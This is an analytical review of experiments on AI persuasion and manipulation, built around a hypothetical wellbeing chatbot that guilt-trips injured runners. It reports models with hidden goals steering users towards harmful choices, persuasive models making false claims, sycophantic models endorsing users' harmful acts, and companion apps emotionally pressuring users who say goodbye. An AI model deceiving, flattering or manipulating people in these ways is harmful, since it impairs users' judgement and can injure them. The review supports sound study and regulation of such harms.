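The cues may still work. Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations, where none of the outcomes differed. They have no count for the health conversations, where explicit steering reversed beliefs in 55% of cases against 41%. Also, only the version without explicit steering told the model not to deceive, so any difference between the two versions could come from the cues, the freedom to mislead, or both.

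The researchers also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when the model maligned other people or cast doubt on sources of information. The correlation with guilt doesn't show that guilt is ineffective, because appeals to guilt were not randomly assigned. A model may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, and the correlation would then be negative even if guilt worked on some of these people. To measure the effect of guilt, researchers would have to randomise whether the model appeals to it.

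Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, so neither shows default behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to it in simulated conversations, where a language model played the participant and one version of Gemini was told only to help the participant reach a decision. Most of the manipulative cues depended on the hidden goal, since this version used them in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for a hidden goal alone and 64.5% for a hidden goal with explicit steering.

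The version without explicit steering is still relevant to unintended manipulation, because many companies give their chatbots a commercial goal and leave the method to the model. If the wellbeing company's instructions said "keep users training every day", its chatbot would be in a similar position. The 8.8% result shows that a model with such a goal can use manipulative cues that nobody asked for. In the EU, a company that argued it had never chosen a manipulative technique would have to explain why it set a goal that predictably produced one.

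### Facts, falsehoods and how long the effect lasts

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told each model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

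The most successful strategy was supplying facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

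A fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but accuracy fell when the researchers pushed the models for more facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

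However, the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. A regulator could use the false claims as evidence of a deceptive technique, but would still need to show that they, rather than the true ones, changed the user's decision. These experiments were not designed to test whether a large number of facts can itself impair someone's judgement.

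Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o in the same way. The March 2025 version moved people about 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and a smaller share of its claims were accurate. The researchers believe the two versions are equal in size, so the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's further training. The experiment can't show whether OpenAI wanted a more persuasive model. But a developer that retrains a model to make it more pleasant or more useful could change its persuasiveness considerably without noticing, unless it tests each release this way.

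### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements in earlier elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. About one third of the effect persisted for more than a month, according to a referee's report in the article's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

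The effects were larger in Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, one of the senior authors, says that roughly one in ten respondents in these two countries switched their vote. That figure is easy to misread because the experiments had no neutral group, and everyone talked to a model that supported one of the two main candidates. In Canada, people who talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the model supporting his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. Part of that gap comes from the pro-Poilievre model reducing support for Carney. Among people who talked to the pro-Carney model, support for him rose by only 5.0 points between the start and the end.

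Facts also mattered in some of these experiments. The pro-Poilievre model raised his share of the vote by 7.2 points in its usual form, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. They found no such difference in vote choice for Carney or in Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate. The researchers intended the models to persuade, but did not intend this difference in accuracy. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that it appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

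Accounts differ on what the participants knew. Nature Asia reports that they were aware the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the article's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and disclosed its purpose only at the end. The difference affects how well the results apply to ordinary chatbots, because people who expect neutral help are probably less guarded. A later experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, reports the corresponding effect. Users of the wellbeing app would be less guarded, since they think of the chatbot as a coach.

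### Comparing models with human persuaders

A company accused of manipulation may answer that its chatbot does nothing a human coach wouldn't do. Several studies have therefore used human persuaders as the baseline. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with people who earned money for persuading others, and found that the model did better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found practically no overall difference between models and humans, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation, which together explained about 82% of the variation between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

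More recent models are clearly more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat about a non-political topic did, while ordinary crowd workers moved it 4.7 points more and the models about 13 or 14. After the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, it still led by 4.1 points.

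The advantage came mainly from speed and volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants could barely tell which persuaders made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

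The same team tested real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than most of Akbulut and colleagues' results on money, perhaps because the participants knew the charity and the request was simple. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

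The human baseline has limited value for a regulator. A human coach who shamed injured clients into running would be manipulating them, so matching him doesn't show that a chatbot isn't manipulative. Beating a debating champion doesn't prove that a chatbot is manipulative, either.

### How the baseline changes the question

These studies measure different things, depending on what the comparison group did, so their effects can't be ranked directly even though they are reported on similar scales.

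| Baseline | What the difference measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | The whole effect of talking to the persuasive model | About 9 points on average (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) |
| A neutral chat with an AI | Persuasion, without the effect of simply chatting to an AI | About 13 to 14 points (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) |
| A short persuasive text | What conversation adds to one-way persuasion | 2.9 to 3.6 points (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) |
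| A human persuader | The model's advantage over a person | 4.1 to 8.2 points (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) |
| A model arguing the other side | The combined pull of two opposing models | 8.4 points in votes for Carney (Lin and colleagues) |
| The same model without orders to use cues | Roughly, what the manipulative cues add | Usually no reliable difference (Akbulut and colleagues) |

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, but by only 3.6 points compared with a 200-word message it had written. About two thirds of its effect would therefore have occurred if people had only read the message. Even the smaller figure is contested. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages designed to engage people through interaction were not clearly more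 persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their result differs sharply from those of smaller studies such as this one.

A strong baseline can also make a persuasive model look harmless. In Akbulut and colleagues' health studies, the cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible participants, compared with 17% in finance. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, which may be why people found them so convincing. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, and the explicitly steered model and its users had behaved just as they did, the model's odds ratio in finance would have been about 0.7 instead of 4.76.

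The weak results in health may also be due to built-in safeguards on medical topics, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect made the conversation stiffer. Participants who talked to the version without explicit steering rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in public policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. The wellbeing company can't assume that its own chatbot would be equally unconvincing, especially if it has trained the chatbot to sound like a friendly coach.

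The right baseline for the accusation against the wellbeing company is still the same chatbot without its appeals to guilt. A neutral chatbot would be a reasonable second choice if the regulator suspected the product as a whole. None of the published experiments cleanly compares the same chatbot with and without guilt, because Akbulut and colleagues changed several cues and the honesty instruction at once.

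### Paid participants, forced attention and low stakes

Nearly all of these participants were crowd workers, people who take online surveys for money. They had to stay for a minimum number of exchanges. Few people would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot, so the experiments overstate what a political campaign could achieve among the public. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 3% of voters would have one, the average effect on the electorate is 0.3 points.

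This objection is weaker for a chatbot that people use every day. Users of the wellbeing app talk to it voluntarily, often for months, about something they care about. That relationship could make them easier to influence than the crowd workers were, and an experiment with a single short conversation between strangers can't reproduce it.

Akbulut and colleagues also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because anyone who searched for the invented charities would have discovered the deception. Real users can look up their symptoms or ask a friend. The restriction probably increased the model's influence, though how much depends on how many users check.

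The effect of the low stakes is harder to determine. Someone with no previous opinion about two imaginary sleep tablets loses nothing by changing her mind, whereas a runner with a sore knee has a strong reason to think carefully. But the runner may also be anxious, in pain and afraid of losing months of training, which could make her easier to persuade. Ethics rules prevent researchers from settling this by exposing people to a serious risk of injury, so they can't run the experiment in the situations that the legal test for significant harm covers.

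Crowd workers may also report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A wish to please the researchers on the day would not easily explain the remaining effect. The decay is also a reason not to expect one conversation to change someone's politics permanently. Persuasion that fades can still lead to injury, though, because a user who is persuaded for only an hour can tear a ligament in that time.

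Results from one country may not transfer to another. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often in the health and policy studies but were more willing to commit money. An EU regulator who relied on an experiment from India, or even from the United States, should expect the company to argue that the results may not apply in the EU.

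### How developers use the results

Google DeepMind uses experiments like these to decide when a model needs closer attention. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, part of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The level is meant to identify models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of evaluation that Akbulut and colleagues used.

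The threshold addresses a different danger from the one in the wellbeing case. King explains that the researchers simulated misuse by explicitly prompting the model to manipulate people. A model that is mediocre at manipulating people when told to could stay below the threshold and still make injured users feel guilty in a product whose owner never asked it to. The announcement also doesn't give the odds ratio at which a model would reach the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close a particular result comes.

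King reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics. This is poor evidence that a chatbot built to give health advice can't manipulate the people who rely on it, though the wellbeing company would probably quote it in its defence. The experiment was about supplements, it compared the model with unusually persuasive cards, and the model's safeguards seem to have limited it.

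OpenAI took a different course. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four categories of risk it would track in its models. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. There is a case for this, since the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and for what. But a regulator investigating a product built on an OpenAI model can't count on finding a persuasion test from before the model's release, and may have to commission one.

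## Experiments in which nobody tells the model to persuade

Nobody told the wellbeing chatbot to persuade, so a fair test of it wouldn't tell the model to persuade either. Researchers have run such tests in two main ways. Some change one behaviour of a model and try to keep everything else the same. Others compare people who talk to an ordinary model with people who talk to a neutral model or to no model at all.

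### What the two comparisons measure

Changing only one behaviour isolates its effect, as in the imagined trial that removed only the chatbot's appeals to guilt. Users respond to the chatbot's words, whether those words came from a manager's instruction, training on ratings or the researchers. The result can therefore be evidence about unintended behaviour even if the researchers produced the behaviour on purpose.

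An investigator must also show that the real product behaves this way when nobody asks it to. She can then combine the two findings. Suppose 30% of injured users get a reply that appeals to guilt, and in an experiment such replies led four more people in every hundred to train. Among 1,000 injured users, about 300 would read an appeal and about 12 more would train because of it. This estimate will be too high if the appeals in the experiment were harsher than the real ones, and too low if the real ones go mainly to people who give in easily.

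A regulator can learn whether users are better off with the product by comparing them with people who have no chatbot, but this comparison won't show which part of the product is responsible.

### Sycophancy in personal disputes

Much of this research concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, for a rate of 87%. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, keeping only those whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate was therefore zero by design, but the models took the writer's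 side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing deception, lawbreaking and other harmful acts.

The article's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of these three numbers. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements remained after this exclusion, so the model explicitly endorsed only about one in ten of the full set. In the original preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their findings also hold when they count implicit approval.

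The experiments then tested how approval affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In a third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. After these live conversations, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the non-sycophantic condition.

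Participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, and those who chatted with the sycophantic model were 13% more willing to use it again. These ratings fit Carroll and colleagues' warning about training on people's approval. Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the model in the live experiment sycophantic, but they checked that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models. Many participants seem not to have noticed the sycophancy, since they frequently called the model "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect.

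This is good evidence that ordinary models use a manipulative technique, if flattery counts as one, and that it changes what people intend to do. It is weaker evidence of impaired judgement. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which could explain why participants gave it less weight, but the researchers did not set out to test that explanation. They also did not follow participants to see whether any friendships ended.

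The comparison is also hard to interpret because the non-sycophantic model openly disapproved of what users had done. The 0.49-point gap could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. So we can't tell from their results whether someone who consults an ordinary chatbot after a quarrel ends up worse off than someone who consults nobody.

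### Sycophancy compared with no chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran both comparisons in one trial (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

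The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The added instruction increased this to 77%. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap between people who lean opposite ways should widen.

| Condition | Gap between people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 |
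| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | About 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left the gap about where it would have been without a chatbot, so its maker could truthfully say that it had no measurable effect. But a regulator could point out that the added sycophancy removed most of the narrowing that the ordinary version produced.

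Participants' accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that they learned something useful. In the tasks without one, a narrower gap may not be an improvement. If someone meant to give a stranger two dollars but gave one after talking to a chatbot, nobody can say whether that was a better decision. The tasks also had little to do with participants' opinions of themselves, unlike a quarrel or a decision to run on a sore knee.

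Conlon and Schwardmann did not tell participants that the chatbots differed in sycophancy, and participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred sycophancy, but that study compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with an even more sycophantic one. People may like about as much agreement as current models give them.

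The trial supports the claim that ordinary models change behaviour, since many of the choices involved real money, but the change was in the opposite direction to the expected harm. Evidence from other studies is mixed on how far the result extends. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and others found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues, although altered models sometimes shifted them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule, and compared an unmodified GPT model with confirming and disconfirming feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann read it as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

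To see whether newer models behave differently, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but none was as sycophantic as the altered chatbot, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This replicates the count on more recent models but does not test the effect on people.

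### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Emotional pressure is closer to the wellbeing case than agreement is. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers coded the app's reply.

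Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers to farewells were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. In three sets of conversations that the researchers examined separately, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, though the share exceeded half in some of the longest ones. If those rates held for the five apps, between 4% and 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative answer to a farewell.

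In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly chose which of six fixed replies each person received. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's answer to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
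| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Says that it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the control did. The promise of one more thing, which plays on the fear of missing out, was the most effective. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, this tactic worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

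Participants reported how they had felt after the answer. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. This analysis is less reliable than the main result because the researchers randomised the answers, not the feelings. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative answer, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. Spending another 40 seconds on a polite goodbye does not clearly show that someone has lost the ability to decide.

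The wellbeing company would probably cite the finding on guilt. But De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt because people had known the chatbot only briefly, and their chatbot made people responsible for its feelings. The wellbeing chatbot, often after months of conversation, tells users that they will let themselves down.

Whether people notice depends on the tactic. When 1,137 other people read the answers as part of a fictional app, they rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Yet the promise of one more thing did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. De Freitas says in an interview (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*) that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, although it works. These findings could both be true if people recognise the tactic when asked about it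 in a survey, but miss it when they are curious about what comes next.

The audit is evidence that these apps used a manipulative technique, and the experiment is evidence that such a technique changes people's behaviour. Neither shows harm, since an extra minute or so of chat isn't harmful. They also don't show who chose the apps' behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues often write as if companies had designed it, but they acknowledge that it might come from training or from developers' instructions, and that the designers may not know how common it is. Flourish proves only that a companion app can operate without the technique.

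### Keeping everything else the same

As in an advertising survey, the control should differ only in the disputed element, but this is harder to arrange in a conversation. In the farewell experiment, the control answer closed the conversation, while each manipulative answer gave the user something to respond to. A harmless question might also have kept people in the chat. Suppose the chatbot had asked whether to save the conversation, and people had stayed for 60 seconds on average. Then 44 of the 82 extra seconds that the fear of missing out appeared to produce would have come from having something to answer, and only 38 from the tactic itself.

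Instructions to a model can have even less predictable side effects. When *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots with high and low sycophancy, their sycophancy ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, so the instructions clearly worked. But the highly sycophantic chatbots also seemed more excited, by 0.46 standard deviations. The scale reasonably treats excitement as part of sycophancy, but a regulator who wants to ban uncritical agreement needs to know whether agreement or excitement caused the effect. A less flattering model may also write shorter replies or give more facts, and both could change how persuasive it is.

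Matched controls reduce this problem. In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied sycophancy and tone separately. People read either approving or critical replies, written in either a warm, human-like style or a machine-like one. Sycophancy had a similar effect in both styles, so a friendly tone is unlikely to have been responsible.

For the wellbeing chatbot, the researchers could generate each reply once and replace only the appeal to guilt with a neutral sentence of about the same length. "You'll be disappointed in yourself if you stop now" might become "Today's run is still in your training plan." People who didn't know the purpose of the test could rate both versions for warmth, clarity and length. The replacement must not warn about the injury, because the experiment would then also measure the effect of the warning.

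In a longer conversation, the two groups' conversations will still diverge, since a user who feels guilty writes a different next message and gets a different answer. The researchers shouldn't try to remove those later differences, because they are part of the guilt's effect.

### Political leanings and writing suggestions

A model can also influence people by producing some opinions more often than others, without flattering or pressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's position, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your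 opinions*. Their answers to a later survey also moved in that direction.

A larger successor, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covers the version published in March 2026. Most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence on them, and warning them beforehand or afterwards did not reduce the effect. Scientific American reports that the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text.

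The researchers also showed some participants the suggestions as static text, a well-matched control because the opinions were the same. The assistant influenced participants more than the static text did, so part of its effect came from offering them words while they wrote.

It is less clear whether this influence bypasses reasoning. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's bias limited which ideas they saw. The study's findings are not strictly causal, but they suggest that a writer could make a reasonable decision about each idea and still end up with a one-sided result. A regulator would have to argue that the hidden filtering was the manipulative technique, since each suggestion might be a fair point.

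*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) studied language models' own leanings, rather than a slant chosen by researchers, during that year's American presidential campaign. The models generally leaned left, and the researchers concluded that the models had unintentionally influenced voters' views. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further towards Biden when the replies they saw were more favourable to him. This is only a correlation, because a voter's own questions help determine how favourable the replies are.

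*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It compares 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and finds that models which look moderate overall often take strongly partisan positions on particular topics, left on some and right on others. In a preregistered experiment, voters randomly assigned to discuss a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's position. That is less than half the average effect of the models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told to persuade people, though the two designs differ. Neither familiarity with language models nor following the news protected people.

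An audit that gives each model a single political score would miss these opposing leanings. But the experiment supports only the claim that users' views changed. A political leaning is not in itself a manipulative technique, and it may influence users through rational persuasion even if the developer never wanted the model to take a side.

### Several weeks of use

Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop than a change of opinion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use ordinary text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The researchers wrote the instructions for both voices, while the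 text version kept ChatGPT's default behaviour.

The results gave little evidence that a more human-like chatbot makes people dependent. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, with regression coefficients of 0.11 or less. The engaging voice had no statistically significant effect on how much people socialised. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

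The adjustment for time makes these comparisons harder to interpret. People used text for 4.4 minutes a day on average and the engaging voice for 6.2, so the voice probably made them talk longer. If longer use does harm, adjusting for it hides some of the harm the voice causes. The content of the chatbot's replies also differed between the voices and text, so the experiment did not change the voice alone. In the engaging voice, 14% of replies ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in text.

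People who used the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how they had started. This is the most alarming finding but also the least secure, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The researchers nonetheless write in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising, but without a group that used no chatbot, they couldn't rule out the holidays or the time of year as the cause.

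For a regulator, the study is mainly relevant to whether harm followed, but it cannot establish that ChatGPT caused any. Participants perceived the engaging voice as more empathetic, which shows that they noticed its manner but not whether they noticed any influence on themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model. The conversations made them feel good at the time, but over several weeks the researchers found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to other people, benefits that human support usually brings. They also found that the conversations changed how participants approached close relationships. Missing out on those benefits is not in itself an injury, but a company that cites user satisfaction to defend its chatbot would have to explain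 why satisfied users didn't gain them.

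## Testing whether users' judgement was impaired

The average effect of a conversation can combine the effects of good reasons, false claims, flattery and pressure. Suppose injured users of the wellbeing app become ten points more willing to train, on a 100-point scale, after talking to the chatbot. Some may have learned that mild soreness often passes. Others may have believed a false claim that swelling is a sign of healing, enjoyed the chatbot's praise for their toughness, or given in to guilt. Any mixture of these influences could produce the same ten-point average, and one user may have responded to all four.

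Intent used to distinguish these cases, and definitions written for AI still rely on it. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), which applies Klenk's indifference view to chatbots, excludes purely accidental influence.

An effects-based test doesn't separate manipulation from persuasion in this way, so an investigator has to find the difference in the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs, so one difference to look for is whether users endorse theirs in this sense.

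### Decisions with a known better option

One way to test for manipulation without proving intent is to give people a decision whose best answer the researchers know, and see whether the chatbot moves them away from it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 233 participants. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for a user with a stated budget and needs. Others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

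Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three GPT-4o agents for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent's instructions gave it a hidden incentive: 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third agent had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

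| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The article's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden incentive, but the gap is still large. The list of tactics made no difference to these rates, so the hidden incentive alone was enough to produce the gap. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, only 13% of those who talked to the agent without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers did not ask about this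 directly.

The study provides weaker evidence about chatbots without a hidden incentive. Even the neutral agent's users switched to a harmful purchase in more than a quarter of cases, but these switches may be ordinary changes of mind, because no group made its choices without a chatbot. The decisions were also hypothetical, and someone could reasonably dispute that venting about a quarrel is a mistake.

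Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided that dispute by making one option mathematically better. Their participants chose between two providers of the same index fund, each of which took a commission from every payment and a percentage of the final value. If provider A charges €2 and 3%, and provider B charges €5 and 1%, then a payment of €100 leaves (100 − 2) × 0.97 = €95.06 with A and (100 − 5) × 0.99 = €94.05 with B. Gains and losses in the index multiply both figures equally, so A is better whatever the market does. B is better for payments of €500, which makes the choice hard to judge at a glance.

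A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen provider. Compared with no advice, promoting the better provider raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, and promoting the worse one cut that share by 29.3 points. The chatbot's influence was about as strong when participants knew it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

These results show that people made costly mistakes, but not how the chatbot caused them. An investor who reasons carefully from a false figure will choose the worse fund, while one who gives in to flattery may choose the better one. If the chatbot used the same tone and equally selective arguments whichever fund it promoted, it would fail this test only when it promoted the worse one. Many personal decisions also lack a clearly better option. Two sensible runners with sore knees, for example, could disagree about whether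 a race they care about is worth the risk of injury.

### What people understood and whether the claims were true

An investigator could instead test what users know. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) did this with political issues in the United States and India. Participants answered questions about an issue and rated their confidence before and after talking to a chatbot. An investigator could similarly ask users of the wellbeing app, before and after a conversation, what another run might do to their knee, what else they could do that day, and how sure they are.

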